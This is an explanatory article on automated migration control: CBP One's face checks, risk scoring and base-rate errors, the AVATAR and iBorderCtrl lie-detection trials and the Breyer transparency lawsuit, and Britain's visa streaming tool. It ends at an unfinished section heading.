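# Automated systems in migration control: lie detectors, risk scores, asylum tools and surveillance towers

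## What automated migration control is and how it can go wrong

Automated migration control is the use of software to decide, or to help officials decide, who may travel to a country, enter it, stay there or receive protection. It is a form of automated decision-making. The software may be a short list of rules that a clerk could apply by hand, or artificial intelligence trained on large numbers of old files. *Automated decision-making and artificial intelligence at European borders* (Yang, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues, 2024), a review of the academic literature, groups two rather different arrangements under this name. An airport e-gate reads a passport, checks the traveller's face against it and opens, and no official takes part unless something fails. A risk system flags a traveller, and an immigration officer then decides, partly based on the flag. Flags are harder to contest,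 because nobody can easily separate the officer's judgment from the software's output afterwards.

### Where software enters the journey

Many people first encounter automated migration control before they leave home, when they fill in a visa form that software may sort before an officer opens it. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), a study of Canada's visa system, lists tasks that immigration authorities now give to algorithms: triage (sorting cases into groups that get different speed or scrutiny), risk assessment, fraud detection and eligibility checks. Since 2015 the Dutch foreign ministry has used profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict something about a person. Its system has scored millions of short-stay applicants using risk indicators such as nationality, gender and age. Officials investigate applicants with a "high risk" score, and Yang and colleagues note that this can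 add months to the wait. The EU plans to screen visa-free travellers too, through an online travel authorisation called ETIAS.

Before a flight into the EU closes, the airline also sends booking and check-in details to a national Passenger Information Unit, which compares every passenger, including EU citizens, with watchlists and risk profiles. At the airport, an e-gate tests whether the passport is genuine, compares the traveller's face or fingerprints with the data on the passport's chip, and checks that the traveller has permission to enter. If the face or fingerprint comparison fails, an officer takes over. For visitors from outside the EU, the new Entry/Exit System also stores a facial image and fingerprints with the date and place of each crossing. The system is not yet working fully everywhere. In September, Liang (2026) reported in *EU lets 9 Schengen countries delay full EES biometric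 checks* that officials had informally let nine countries postpone the full checks.

Other systems watch for people who cross borders away from checkpoints. Frontex, the EU's border agency, flies planes and drones that stream video to specialists in a control room in Warsaw. Its aircraft flew 1,000 missions in 2022. Eurosur, the network through which Frontex and national authorities share information, includes software that tracks vessels, predicts their positions and picks out unusual movements. On the US border, surveillance towers find and classify moving objects without an operator watching.

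Someone who then asks for asylum may be interviewed with the help of software. The European Parliament's research service (2025) found that several EU states use dialect recognition to check where an applicant comes from, and that some have tools that transliterate names, transcribe speech or match related cases. IEMed's *The use of AI tools in asylum procedures* (2025) also covers self-registration platforms and text-mining. According to Verfassungsblog, a site for constitutional lawyers, AI has reached German asylum courts, and the Austrian office that researches applicants' home countries is testing a chatbot.

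The last stages of migration control are detention and return. In the United States, immigration officers have used a software risk assessment to help decide whether to detain or release people after arrest. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights is examining return procedures, along with visas, asylum and residence permits, in *Use of artificial intelligence in asylum and immigration procedures*.

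### Five types of system

Yang and colleagues sort the systems at EU borders into four types by purpose. Three were in use when they wrote: biometric identity checks (which use measurements of the body, such as a face or fingerprint), risk assessment, and border monitoring. The fourth, lie and emotion detection, was only being tested, in projects such as AVATAR and iBorderCtrl. Their scheme does not list asylum casework tools as a separate type, but these are now common enough to need their own row. The types differ most in how anyone could find out that the software was wrong.

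| Type | What the software estimates | What would settle whether it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric identity check | Whether two faces or prints belong to one person | The person's real identity |
| Risk assessment | How likely a person is to overstay, commit a crime or use a false identity | What the person does if admitted, or proof of identity |
| Border monitoring | Whether a moving object is a person, vehicle or vessel, and where it is heading | A patrol that goes to look |
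| Lie and emotion detection | Whether a person is lying, or what the person feels | Independent proof of the facts, or of the feeling |
| Asylum casework tool | Where an accent comes from, or what an interview contained | The person's true origin, or the full record |

### CBP One: an identity check in front of the asylum queue

Even an identity check, which tests only whether a face belongs to the person presenting it, can have serious consequences when a right depends on passing it. U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) launched the phone app CBP One in October 2020 for certain travellers and cargo carriers. In January 2023, after record numbers of people had reached the Mexican border, CBP added a function for booking an appointment at one of eight official crossings. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The CBP Home Mobile Application and "Self-Departure"* (2025), this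 function was first for people with humanitarian exemptions from a pandemic-era entry ban, and from May 2023 for all asylum seekers in northern or central Mexico. The government's stated aim was shorter lines and "safe, orderly, and humane processing". By November 2024, the number of appointments had reached 904,530.

Users of the CBP One app had to submit a selfie. According to EPIC, an American privacy group, software compared the photo with images in a government face-matching service, and a liveness test looked for signs that a real person was in front of the camera. EPIC added that an appointment was then the only lawful way to cross the border and claim asylum. Amnesty International's *CBP One Mobile Application Violates the Rights of People Seeking Asylum* (2024) called compulsory use of the app a clear breach of refugee law.

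Shelters in Mexico soon reported that the camera check was failing on Black asylum seekers. The Border Chronicle's *Facing Bias* gathered accounts from Reynosa and Tijuana, where many Haitians were waiting. Erika Pinheiro, director of the aid group Al Otro Lado, said in the BBC's *At US border, tech issues plague new migrant applications* that people with darker skin got more error messages and that many could not upload a photo. Some had stood under construction site lights. Pinheiro also blamed old phones and weak signal.

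CBP denied that face matching was at fault. At a congressional hearing covered by Defense Daily, a CBP official blamed the errors on the liveness test and said that new procedures had fixed it. Representative Maxwell Frost replied that complaints about darker skin were still coming in. A later report by the DHS Office of Inspector General, *CBP Did Not Thoroughly Plan CBP One Risks and Opportunities Implement Improvements*, concluded that CBP had expanded the app without formally assessing the technical risks and had at first ignored the design of the liveness test. As one consequence, according to FedScoop's *CBP could have better prepared for tech challenges with app, watchdog says*, there were far more face scans than the contractor expected, and error messages multiplied.

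Overload therefore explains some of the trouble. The evidence for a gap by skin colour comes from what aid workers saw, and there is no measured error rate. The gap is still plausible, because in 2022 the US standards institute NIST found that most face-recognition algorithms still made more errors on darker-skinned people, though many had improved and some showed little or no difference, according to Biometric Update's *Cherry picking old stats undermines US border biometrics criticism*. Whatever the cause, an error message kept these people out of the queue without any official refusing them, and it came with no reasons or right of appeal.

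CBP One's asylum function ended at noon on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office. U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) cancelled every outstanding appointment, according to its announcement, *CBP Removes Scheduling Functionality in CBP One™ App* (2025). The same day, plaintiffs in an existing lawsuit asked the court for an emergency conference and for permission to file further arguments about the end of the appointments, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CBP ends CBP One scheduling system and cancels upcoming appointments*. In March CBP renamed the app CBP Home and added a feature that lets people without legal status tell the government that they intend to leave. Since June 2025 another app, CBP Link, has handled border entry and CBP Home has served only "self-deportation", according to the Project's *CBP announces the launch of CBP Link*, but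 neither app took over the asylum appointments.

### How the errors arise

A system that flags people can fail in two ways. A false positive is a person wrongly flagged, such as an honest visitor whom the software marks as a likely overstayer. A false negative is a person wrongly missed. Officials using a given system can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. If they lower the score that triggers a flag, for example, they catch more overstayers but also flag more honest visitors.

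In face matching, a "positive" is a match, so a false positive confuses two different people and a false negative fails to recognise the rightful holder of a passport. A false positive at an e-gate mostly lets an impostor through, but against a watchlist it turns an innocent traveller into a suspect. A 2019 NIST study, quoted by Yang and colleagues, found false positives most frequent among West African, East African and East Asian faces and least frequent among Eastern Europeans. The people whom CBP One locked out suffered false negatives, because the app failed to accept their faces as genuine.

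How many flags are wrong also depends on the base rate, the share of people who really have the trait that the system looks for. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* relays figures from the US government's audit office: border officials had scanned the faces of more than 16 million passengers and found seven impostors. Suppose, purely for illustration, that such a check wrongly stopped one honest traveller in 10,000. That sounds excellent, yet it would stop about 1,600 honest people for the sake of seven. Lie detectors at borders run into the same arithmetic with much worse error rates. (A defender of the scans could answer that they deter impostors from trying, which the count of seven cannot show.)

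The usual safeguard is a human in the loop, an official who must act on the system's output or approve it before it takes effect. How well this works depends on the official. People tend to accept a machine's output with too little checking, which is known as automation bias. Long queues make this more likely in migration work, because officers have little time to reopen files that the software has already sorted. Officers may also have more reason to follow a flag than to override it, since they can blame the system if the flag is wrong but are held responsible if they clear a flagged traveller who turns out to be dangerous.

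Bias can also enter through the data. Software trained on past visa decisions learns any bias that influenced them, and Yang and colleagues cite research showing that border officers sometimes use ethnic profiling. Once the software is running, it can create a feedback loop. A nationality with a high risk score gets more scrutiny, which leads to more refusals, and those refusals become data that keep the score high. Critics said this happened with Britain's visa streaming tool, which rated applicants red, amber or green.

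### Why the true answer is rarely known

These errors are very hard to count. Counting false positives requires finding out the truth about the people the system flagged, and in migration the decision itself often makes that impossible. If software predicts that an applicant will overstay and an officer refuses the visa, the applicant stays at home and nobody learns whether the prediction was right. An applicant who gets the visa and overstays does leave a trace, at least where the state records exits. The authority can therefore see some of its false negatives but almost none of its false positives, so the mistakes it can see give it reason to be more suspicious of applicants.

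Deportation hides errors in a similar way. If an official rejects an asylum claim because software placed the applicant's accent in the wrong country, the evidence of the mistake may be what happens to the applicant after return, and states seldom follow up on the people they send back. Appeals reveal some errors, but only for people who had the time, money and right to appeal. An authority could learn more by ignoring the flag for a random sample of applicants and watching what they do, but it would have to admit some people it distrusts.

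Sometimes even basic counts are missing. The Migration Policy Institute's *U.S. Deportations and "Self-Deportations" in the First 18 Months* (2026) notes that the Department of Homeland Security has published no detailed enforcement data since January 2025. The institute therefore made its own estimate, largely from freedom-of-information records, of about 980,000 deportations by the end of July 2026. In Europe, Yang and colleagues' review listed the effectiveness of border systems as a question researchers had yet to answer.

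### The case for automation and the grounds of challenge

Governments turn to software mainly because they have so many cases to handle. In its migration strategy of January 2026, the European Commission promises tools to improve "the quality, consistency and timeliness of decision making" (quoted in the European Student Think Tank's *Automating Asylum*, 2026). Border agencies also argue that cameras and drones improve safety, because they can go where an officer would be in danger and can find a boat in distress or a person lost in the desert. Honkonen (2025), a Finnish politician reporting to the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, accepts that AI may also make services easier for migrants to reach, but insists that it must not undermine fundamental rights.

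The claim that these systems are faster is the easiest to test, since an authority can time its own decisions. The consistency argument is weaker than it sounds because, although software can even out the differences between lenient and harsh officers, it also applies a bad rule to every applicant the rule covers. A drone that spots a sinking boat helps save the people aboard only if a ship then goes to them.

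People who object can ask for judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether its decision was right. This suits the field because a claimant can rarely prove that a prediction was false. Challengers have four main grounds, besides the duties that the EU's AI Act adds.

Discrimination is the most direct legal objection to these systems. The European Convention on Human Rights and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights both prohibit it, and a system that uses nationality as a risk indicator is plainly open to the claim. A system can also discriminate by working less well for some groups, or because the state tests it only on foreigners.

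Data protection law requires a lawful basis and a specified purpose for using personal data. Some systems must also have an impact assessment, a written study of the risks to people's rights, before they start. The EU's data protection supervisor reprimanded Frontex in 2022 for moving its data to the cloud without one. A challenge under data protection law can succeed even when nobody can show that the software made a mistake.

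Fair procedure includes the right, protected by Article 47 of the Charter, to know the reasons for a decision and contest them in court. A traveller who does not know why a system flagged them can hardly contest it, and even the developers of some AI systems cannot explain the flags. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that self-learning AI may not be used to screen airline passenger data.

Access to documents often has to come before the other three, since people cannot challenge a system they have never heard of. Transparency laws let journalists, researchers and campaigners ask for manuals, contracts and test results, and the answer may be the first public evidence that a tool exists. Verfassungsblog reports that Austria's interior ministry confirmed the chatbot trial in its asylum office when it answered a research project's request for information.

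## AVATAR and iBorderCtrl: kiosks meant to detect lies

Border officers often have to judge whether a traveller is telling the truth, and people are poor at it. In Security Today (2011), Douglas Derrick, who helped develop a kiosk meant to detect lies, put human accuracy at 54%, barely better than chance. Supporters of automated deception detection believe that software can do better by analysing a person's face, voice, eyes or body.

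Two publicly funded projects have tried lie-detection software at real borders. AVATAR, which the University of Arizona built with US homeland security money, is a kiosk with an animated interviewer. iBorderCtrl, which cost the EU €4.5 million between 2016 and 2019, put a similar interviewer on the traveller's own computer. In the best-documented trials of both, nobody measured how often the software was right about real travellers.

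### How AVATAR works

AVATAR stands for Automated Virtual Agent for Truth Assessment in Real-Time. Its makers worked at BORDERS, a research centre that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) funds at the university. An animated face on the kiosk's screen asks questions aloud while a camera, microphone and eye tracker record the person answering. The software looks for changes in voice, gaze, pupils or posture that might accompany a lie. Human agents then take a closer look at anyone it flags, as San Diego State University's *The Lie-Detecting Security Kiosk of the Future* (2016) explains.

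Nunamaker, Golob and colleagues give the fullest account of the kiosk at work in *Field Tests of an AVATAR Interviewing System for Trusted Traveler Applicants*. They ran two trials at a border post in Nogales, Arizona, in the winter of 2011–12 and in August 2012. The volunteers were applying to SENTRI, a programme that lets pre-approved travellers use fast lanes at the Mexican border. Staff could not keep up with applications, because every applicant needed an interview of about 20 minutes and an officer could manage only eight to ten a day. Several kiosks running side by side could ask the routine questions, leaving officers to concentrate on the answers that looked odd.

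An applicant in Nogales pressed a red button and heard yes-or-no questions, such as whether they had ever used illegal drugs or broken customs law. The speech recognition software recognized only "yes", "no" and "repeat". The team had six weeks to prepare and used only one sensor, the microphone. For each answer, the software measured features of the voice and compared them with how that person normally sounded. The officer then saw the answers on a tablet, with normal ones in green, those with one unusual measurement in orange, and those with more than one in red.

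The personal baseline is a sensible precaution because it stops the software from flagging people who are nervous throughout the interview. But it doesn't protect an applicant who is calm when asked about their address and uneasy when asked about drugs, as many honest people must be.

### What the trials found

AVATAR completed 258 interviews in Nogales. In the first trial, 34% of the answers came up orange or red. In the second, where yellow replaced orange, the share of yellow and red answers was 39%, or about five for every applicant. During one interview the software flagged 16 of 21 answers. Yet these were people who had already passed checks against criminal, customs and terrorism databases, and officers rejected few applicants at this stage. Most of the flags probably had nothing to do with lying, but nobody checked, because the team had put off testing their accuracy until a later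 study. (The makers presented a flag as a reason to ask a follow-up question, and the trial's rules kept the flags out of decisions on applications.)

Nunamaker and colleagues compared the flags across groups. They found no significant difference between American and Mexican citizens, or between interviews in English and Spanish, and concluded that there was no cultural bias. Their data don't establish this, because software can flag two groups equally often and still be wrong more often about one of them. Detecting that would require checking the flags against whether each person had lied.

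The observers' field notes are less favourable than the summary. The speech recognition sometimes took "yes" for "no". Some officers did not know that the tablet application existed, and one thought that "voice quality", a reason for a flag, referred to the microphone. Officers trained to watch people's behaviour tended to ignore flags based on the voice. Some interviewed applicants before sending them to the kiosk, so the kiosk duplicated their work. The officers had received no formal training on the system, so the notes are weak evidence of how they would treat it in regular use, but they do show that giving officers a tablet is not enough to ensure human oversight.

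In December 2013, Frontex sponsored a five-day test of the kiosk at Bucharest's main airport, according to the University of Arizona's *BORDERS' Avatar on Duty in Bucharest Airport* (2013). Specialists in document fraud and trafficking took part, along with students from the Romanian police academy. *UA-developed avatar is helping to screen new arrivals at Bucharest airport* (2014) reports that the results would be used to decide how the system might serve in future. No accuracy figure from the test seems to have been made public. Privacy International's *US finds border AI kiosk system too slow for operational use* also reports that Canada's border agency ran its own test in 2016.

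### The accuracy its makers gave

The developers' published accuracy figures vary widely. Derrick told Security Today that the kiosk was right about 89% of the time in laboratory studies. In The Daily Wildcat, the University of Arizona's student newspaper, Derrick gave 84% for the sensors alone and 93% with voice analysis added. Privacy International puts the team's claimed success rate at 60 to 75%.

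In a 2010 exercise in Warsaw with border guards from EU countries, half of the guards packed mock bombs in suitcases and tried to get past the kiosk. Derrick said that it caught all the bombers and also flagged some of the innocent guards. The result means little without the number of innocent guards flagged, because a kiosk that flagged everybody would also have caught all the bombers. The proportion of participants carrying bombs was also far higher than at any real airport.

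Aaron Elkins, another of the developers, was franker about the difficulty in San Diego State University's *Lie-detecting Kiosk Can Catch Deceptive Travelers* (2018), saying "there is no Pinocchio's nose". In the experiment it describes, eye tracking worked best, because would-be smugglers avoided looking at a picture of drugs on the screen. Elkins said that other measurements work better in other situations, and that people from different cultures respond differently to questioning. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that the kiosk was "fully ready for implementation". If the useful signal changes with the setting and the culture, an agency would have to test the kiosk again in each place it wanted to use it.

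### iBorderCtrl: an interview at home

iBorderCtrl did away with the kiosk. According to the EU General Court's *Sentenza del Tribunale (Decima Sezione)* (2021), the judgment in a later lawsuit over the project's documents, the EU's Research Executive Agency signed the grant in April 2016, for three years' work. The purpose was to process legitimate travellers faster and to spot illegal activity sooner. AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group, records the further claims that the system would lighten guards' workload and reduce their "subjective errors".

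The process had two stages. Meyer's *AI Lie Detector?* (2018) reported that travellers uploaded their passport, visa and proof of funds before the journey. They then answered questions on webcam from an on-screen border guard, a brown-haired man in a navy blue uniform. According to The Intercept's *We Tested Europe’s New Lie Detector for Travelers* (2019), the traveller then received a QR code, which a guard at the border scanned with a handheld tablet. The guard also took fingerprints and compared the webcam image with the passport. The tablet showed a score out of 100, and the system classed people as medium or high risk by how many of their answers it had marked as false.

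The lie detector itself came from Manchester Metropolitan University, where researchers had already patented a system called Silent Talker. O’Shea, Crockett and colleagues (2018), in *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing*, describe how it gets from a video of a face to a verdict on an answer:

1. Neural networks (software that learns patterns from examples) find the head, the eyes and other objects in each frame of the video.
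2. Pattern detectors record the state of each object, such as whether the left eye is open, half closed or closed.
3. The software tracks how these states change over one second, or 30 frames. Each tracked feature is a "channel". There are 38 channels, covering the eyes, the face, the angle of the face and a few other things.
4. A final neural network, trained on people playing liars and truth-tellers, takes the 38 channels and gives that second a score between −1 (truthful) and +1 (deceptive).
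5. The software averages the scores of all the usable seconds in an answer. An average of +0.05 or more counts as deceptive and −0.05 or less as truthful. Anything in between counts as unknown.

The band for "unknown" is very narrow on the scale from −1 to +1, so even a slight lean to one side is enough for the software to label an answer a lie. O'Shea and colleagues set these starting values by trial and expected to adjust them after the first pilot runs. In the finished system, the on-screen guard would change its manner based on the previous answer's score.

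Silent Talker was a response to psychologists who objected that no single gesture reveals a liar, and its makers agree. They assume that lying brings stress, mental effort, attempts at self-control and sometimes pleasure in fooling someone, and they let the network find combinations of tiny movements that go with these states. They call these movements microgestures, to distinguish them from micro-expressions, the fleeting signs of emotion that the psychologist Paul Ekman made famous. As a result, nobody can say what the network is responding to. According to Patrick Breyer's *iBorderCtrl*, a page by the German politician who brought the lawsuit, the developers say they do not know which signs the system takes for deception.

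### The experiment

The published evidence for iBorderCtrl's lie detector is a single experiment with 32 volunteers. Fifteen told the truth, packing a suitcase with ordinary holiday things and answering 13 questions about who they were, what was in the case, and a friend or relative who could confirm their identity. The other 17 played liars. Each received a false name, a short life story and an invented relative in the EU, and an assistant put a forbidden item in a perfume box in their suitcase. The item was seeds, a packet of soap powder standing in for drugs, or a test tube that supposedly held an infectious disease. Volunteers saw a still picture of a guard and heard the questions in a synthetic voice, while a researcher at another screen chose when to play each one.

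O'Shea and colleagues cut the videos into more than 86,000 one-second slices and tested the network in two ways. First they trained it on most of the slices, and it correctly labelled almost 97% of the rest. But as they point out, slices from the same person could be in both the training and the test data, so the network could do well partly by learning how each volunteer behaved.

The second test was much closer to what a border would require. The researchers set aside one liar and one truth-teller, trained the network on the other 30 people, and tested it on those two. They did this nine times with randomly chosen pairs. Average accuracy fell to 73.66% for liars and 75.55% for truth-tellers. The figure of about 75% (sometimes 76%) in accounts of the project comes from this test.

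Accuracy varied widely from person to person. The network labelled all of the material correctly for five of the nine liars, but only 10% for another. For the truth-tellers, accuracy ranged from 38% to 100%. These percentages must refer to slices or answers, because a whole person can only be classified correctly or incorrectly. If each person is judged by the majority of their material, the network got seven of nine liars and six of nine truth-tellers right, and two more truth-tellers were ties. Overall this is better than chance, but with so few people, a rough statistical estimate puts the true average accuracy anywhere between 60% and 90%, even for volunteers just like these.

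O'Shea and colleagues called the results promising but said they had too little data. Only three of the 15 truth-tellers were women, and only four of the 17 liars were Asian or Arab. They hoped that more volunteers and better tuning would raise accuracy on people the system had not seen before.

Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik (2019), in *The politics of deceptive borders*, are more pessimistic. They suspect overfitting, which happens when software learns quirks of its training examples that do not hold for anyone else. Because slices from one person resemble each other, the 86,000 slices in effect gave the network only 30 examples of how people behave, with 38 measurements to tell them apart. Overfitting would explain the large drop in accuracy between the two tests. They also doubt that a camera taking 30 frames a second can catch micro-expressions, which researchers typically film at 200.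 That objection is weaker, because the makers say they measure something else.

### Why acted lies say little about real ones

Even a much larger experiment of this kind would not reproduce the stakes of a real border interview. The volunteers lied because a researcher told them to, and nothing bad happened to those who failed. At a real border, a smuggler faces prison, and an honest family may fear losing a holiday or a place of safety. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, citing earlier research, say that liars and truth-tellers both work hard to appear honest when an interview has consequences. This could shrink the difference between them that the software depends on.

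Another flaw in the experiment was that the people playing liars had to remember a name and life story they had only just learned, while the truth-tellers talked about themselves. The network may therefore have picked up signs of recalling unfamiliar facts rather than signs of lying. A real traveller who lies about, say, planning to work illegally would still give their own name and date of birth without effort. An honest traveller who struggles to remember a hotel's address might resemble the people playing liars.

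Researchers have tried to make the lies they study more realistic. In some experiments, the AVATAR team offered participants large bonuses for convincing a professional interviewer. Another group used recordings of court trials and labelled the testimony as truthful or deceptive using verdicts and police checks. The people testifying had real stakes, but a mistaken verdict could produce a wrong label.

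Wider research on lie detection gives little reason for optimism. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik cite a 2003 analysis of 158 possible signs of deception, which found most of them unreliable. In the same year, the US National Research Council concluded that even a polygraph as good as its sellers claimed would produce too many false positives for screening large groups. It also warned that people can learn to beat the test. Voice analysis, the only method that AVATAR used in Nogales, has a particularly poor record. In one study, a commercial voice stress analyser caught 15% of the people who were lying. Britain's welfare department spent £2.4 million testing another voice product before deciding that it was not useful. AVATAR uses different software, so these failures do not show how well it works, but buyers should demand stronger evidence because of them.

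O'Shea and colleagues are equally critical of rival methods. They write that voice stress analysis performs no better than chance, and that studies of micro-expressions do not make a persuasive case for using them at borders. They defend Silent Talker on the grounds that it combines many signals and does not rely on any particular theory of lying. But neural networks can find a pattern in almost any data, including data with random labels, so only tests on people whose data was not used in training can support this defence.

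Techdirt's *Europe's Latest Border Security Efforts Combines Junk Science With Lie Detectors* quotes a scientific text as saying that attempts to infer what people feel from facial movements alone, without regard to context, are "at best incomplete and at worst entirely lack validity". Detecting lies is harder still than detecting emotions, because even if software could reliably identify fear in a traveller's face, that fear might come from lying, from a bad experience with police, or from worry about missing a connection.

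### A journalist fails the test

iBorderCtrl's pilots ran for nine months at Hungary's border with Serbia, Latvia's with Russia and Greece's with North Macedonia, as Warin (2019), in *AI Border Guards are Being Tested at the Edge of Fortress Europe*, reported. Travellers could choose whether to take part. A reporter from The Intercept did so in 2019, before crossing from Serbia into Hungary, and answered every question honestly. The system marked four of the 16 answers as false and gave the reporter a score of 48 out of 100. A Hungarian policeman who looked at the result said that the system was recommending further checks, but nobody carried them out. The reporter obtained the score only later, through a formal request under data protection law.

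This case closely matches the published experiment, although one case cannot establish an error rate. If the network wrongly labels about a quarter of honest people's answers, an honest traveller who answers 16 questions should expect about four false alarms.

The pilots could have produced much better evidence than one reporter's visit, but did not. Patrick Breyer said that the EU's home affairs commissioner, in reply to parliamentary questions, conceded that the project had not evaluated what share of people the system classed as liars, how often it was wrong, or whether it made more mistakes about some groups than others. The error rate would have been difficult to measure anyway, because people with a serious lie to hide were unlikely to volunteer and the researchers would have needed independent proof of whether each traveller's answers were true.

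### What 76% accuracy would mean at a border

Suppose the software works slightly better at a real border than it did in the laboratory, and correctly classifies 76% of liars and 76% of honest people. Suppose also that 10,000 travellers take the test and 1% of them are lying.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | 76 | 24 | 100 |
| Honest | 2,376 | 7,524 | 9,900 |
| All travellers | 2,452 | 7,548 | 10,000 |

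About 3% of the flagged travellers (76 of 2,452) are lying, and the other 97% are honest. As with the airport face scans that looked for impostors, this happens because honest travellers far outnumber dishonest ones, here by 99 to one.

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on the share of travellers who lie, which nobody knows. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik used the accuracy figures from the experiment to calculate that if 5% of travellers lie, about 14% of flags are correct. Roughly one traveller in four would have to be lying, by their calculation, before a flag was as likely to be right as wrong.

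In the table's example, guards who questioned 2,452 people at random would meet about 25 liars, while the same number chosen by the software would include 76, about three times as many. But guards would have to question almost a quarter of all travellers, which works against the aim of speeding up the border, and 24 of the 100 liars would still get through with a good score. The calculation also favours the software, because it assumes that laboratory accuracy carries over to the border and treats the published figures as percentages of people, when they seem to be percentages of pieces of video or answers.

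Detecting lies is also different from detecting threats. People lie at borders because they are embarrassed or think a simple answer will save time, and a refugee may travel under a false name for good reason. A courier who does not know what is in a suitcase can say, without lying, that it contains nothing illegal.

### The reply that a guard decides

iBorderCtrl's makers responded to worries about false positives by saying that the software only advises. *Can You Trick an AI Lie Detector?*, an article on the trade site Intelligent Automation Network, described it as a "human in the loop" system. The makers also argued on the project's website that problems of discrimination and dignity could not arise while the test was voluntary.

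The first point is somewhat persuasive. A false positive that leads only to two more minutes of questions is a nuisance travellers already put up with from human guards. A guard can also check a hotel booking or call a relative, which the software cannot.

But the guard has little basis for deciding whether to believe the score. A guard who doubts a passport can examine it, but a score of 48 comes with no reasons, and the guard was not there when the traveller answered the questions. The base-rate calculation suggests that guards should disregard most flags, though automation bias makes them less likely to do so. In the few observations from the trials, however, officers paid too little attention to the flags. Officers in Nogales often ignored them, and the Hungarian policeman did not order the checks. If that became normal, honest travellers would be harmed less, but the system would have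 little purpose.

Travellers also have trouble contesting the advice. The Intercept found that the project did not usually disclose results to the people tested, and that travellers refused entry would in most cases never learn whether the interview played a part. The argument about consent would no longer hold if a government made the interview compulsory.

### The lawsuit over the documents

Outsiders trying to assess iBorderCtrl had little information beyond the experiment and a website. In November 2018 Patrick Breyer, a civil liberties activist in Germany's Pirate Party, asked the European Commission for the documents on the project's approval and those the consortium had since produced. The documents included the ethics adviser's first report, a study of profiling and the risk of stigmatising people, a legal review and several progress reports. The Research Executive Agency, which managed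 the grant, refused most of the request in January 2019 because it said disclosure would harm the consortium's commercial interests. Breyer sued in March.

Breyer argued that the public had paid for the research and had a right to know whether it was scientifically sound, ethical and legal. The agency replied that iBorderCtrl was only a research project, that the grant rules already required the consortium to publish its results, and that the project had taken fundamental rights into account. In court, its lawyer said that "democratic control of research funding is not necessary", according to Patrick Breyer's *Transparency lawsuit against secret EU surveillance research*.

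In December 2021, the EU General Court partly annulled the refusal in case T-158/19. The agency had not dealt with the request for the approval documents. It had also withheld too much of the ethics and legal papers and several others, because commercial confidentiality did not cover everything in them. The agency had to release passages that discussed such technology in general terms, but it could withhold the progress reports and information about iBorderCtrl's own tools.

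The judges agreed that the public has an interest in an informed, democratic debate about whether such technology is desirable and deserves public money. They thought the results the consortium would publish could serve as the basis for this debate. The commissioner's reply to parliament showed the weakness of this reasoning, because the public cannot learn from published results how often the system wrongly accuses people if the project never worked that out.

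Breyer appealed. He no longer disputed that some of the material was commercially sensitive, but argued that the public interest should outweigh this. The EU's Court of Justice dismissed the appeal in September 2023 (case C-135/22 P). It did find two mistakes in the lower court's reasoning, according to *Breyer Case*, a summary by the law firm De Bandt. The General Court had relied on the right of EU institutions and governments to see the results, even though that right does not give the public access. It had also relied on the consortium's duty to respect fundamental rights, which does not prove that the consortium complied. Neither mistake changed the outcome, because the General Court had offered both points only as additional reasons.

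After the first judgment, the agency handed over many documents with extensive redactions, and Patrick Breyer, the claimant, put them online. He lists what remains secret, including the project's discussion of false positives and false negatives, its plans for reducing the risk of stigmatisation, the legal requirements for the technology, and the progress reports. In *Breyer’s lawsuit forces EU to publish secret AI surveillance research*, he says the released parts prove that everyone involved knew using the lie detector would be illegal and unethical. No court has endorsed his interpretation.

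The consortium's communication plan does support part of it. While the case was still running, Breyer recovered the plan's blacked-out text by technical means and published it, and the court later made Breyer bear some of the costs for doing so. In the plan, the consortium acknowledged that "a statutory legal basis will be required" for deception detection at borders, and proposed approaching members of parliament, the Commission and border authorities to encourage the necessary reforms. Planning for future use is common in applied research, but this plan weakens the agency's argument that iBorderCtrl was only an experiment and that the public could wait for the results, since the consortium was meanwhile preparing to lobby for a change in the law.

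Both courts ruled only on access to documents, not on whether a border authority may lawfully use a lie detector. The EU General Court noted that Breyer had not claimed any violation of the rights of people in the pilots.

### Whether any border uses such a system now

No border authority is publicly known to use AVATAR, iBorderCtrl or a similar lie detector in its regular checks. The iBorderCtrl pilots ended in 2019.

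The EU funded a further project, TRESSPASS, which according to Patrick Breyer included tests of technology to "assess the sincerity of the traveller". Members of the Manchester team described another automated detector in *Deception in the eyes of deceiver* (Khan, Crockett and colleagues, 2021). The EU's AI Act classes polygraphs and similar tools in migration control as high-risk systems, which it allows subject to conditions.

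## Britain's visa streaming tool: red, amber and green applicants

From 2015 to 2020 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, used software called the streaming tool to label visa applications red, amber or green before an officer decided them. Unlike AVATAR and iBorderCtrl, which never got beyond trials, the tool was in everyday use. By 2018 the Home Office was deciding 3.4 million visa applications a year, according to *An inspection of the Home Office’s Network Consolidation Programme* (Bolt, 2020). David Bolt was then the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration. Outsiders know what the colours did mainly from the inspector's reports, which go to parliament.

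### How an application got its colour

*An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (Bolt, 2017) describes the tool as a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that led to a colour rating. Applicants filled in a form online and gave their fingerprints and documents at an application centre. A clerk then entered the application, and the tool rated it. Green meant low risk, amber meant the evidence was thin or evenly balanced, and red meant the applicant's circumstances made refusal more likely. The Home Office introduced the tool office by office, starting with Croydon in early 2015 and reaching Istanbul in August 2016.

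In its reply to Bolt's 2020 report, the Home Office named three inputs to the tool: a list of nationalities that officials could lawfully examine more closely, risk data from its intelligence staff, and local warning signs that those staff had researched. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020), anyone whose nationality was on the list automatically got a red rating. Other nationalities could still contribute to an amber or red rating when combined with other factors.

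The list and the weight of each factor were secret. The Home Office argued that publishing them would help dishonest applicants manipulate the system and harm Britain's relations with other countries. The first reason makes sense for the local warning signs, since an applicant who knew that a certain employer's name raised suspicion could leave it out. It is much weaker for nationality, because few applicants can change theirs. The diplomatic reason is probably the real one, because no government would want its citizens on such a list.

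### What the colour changed

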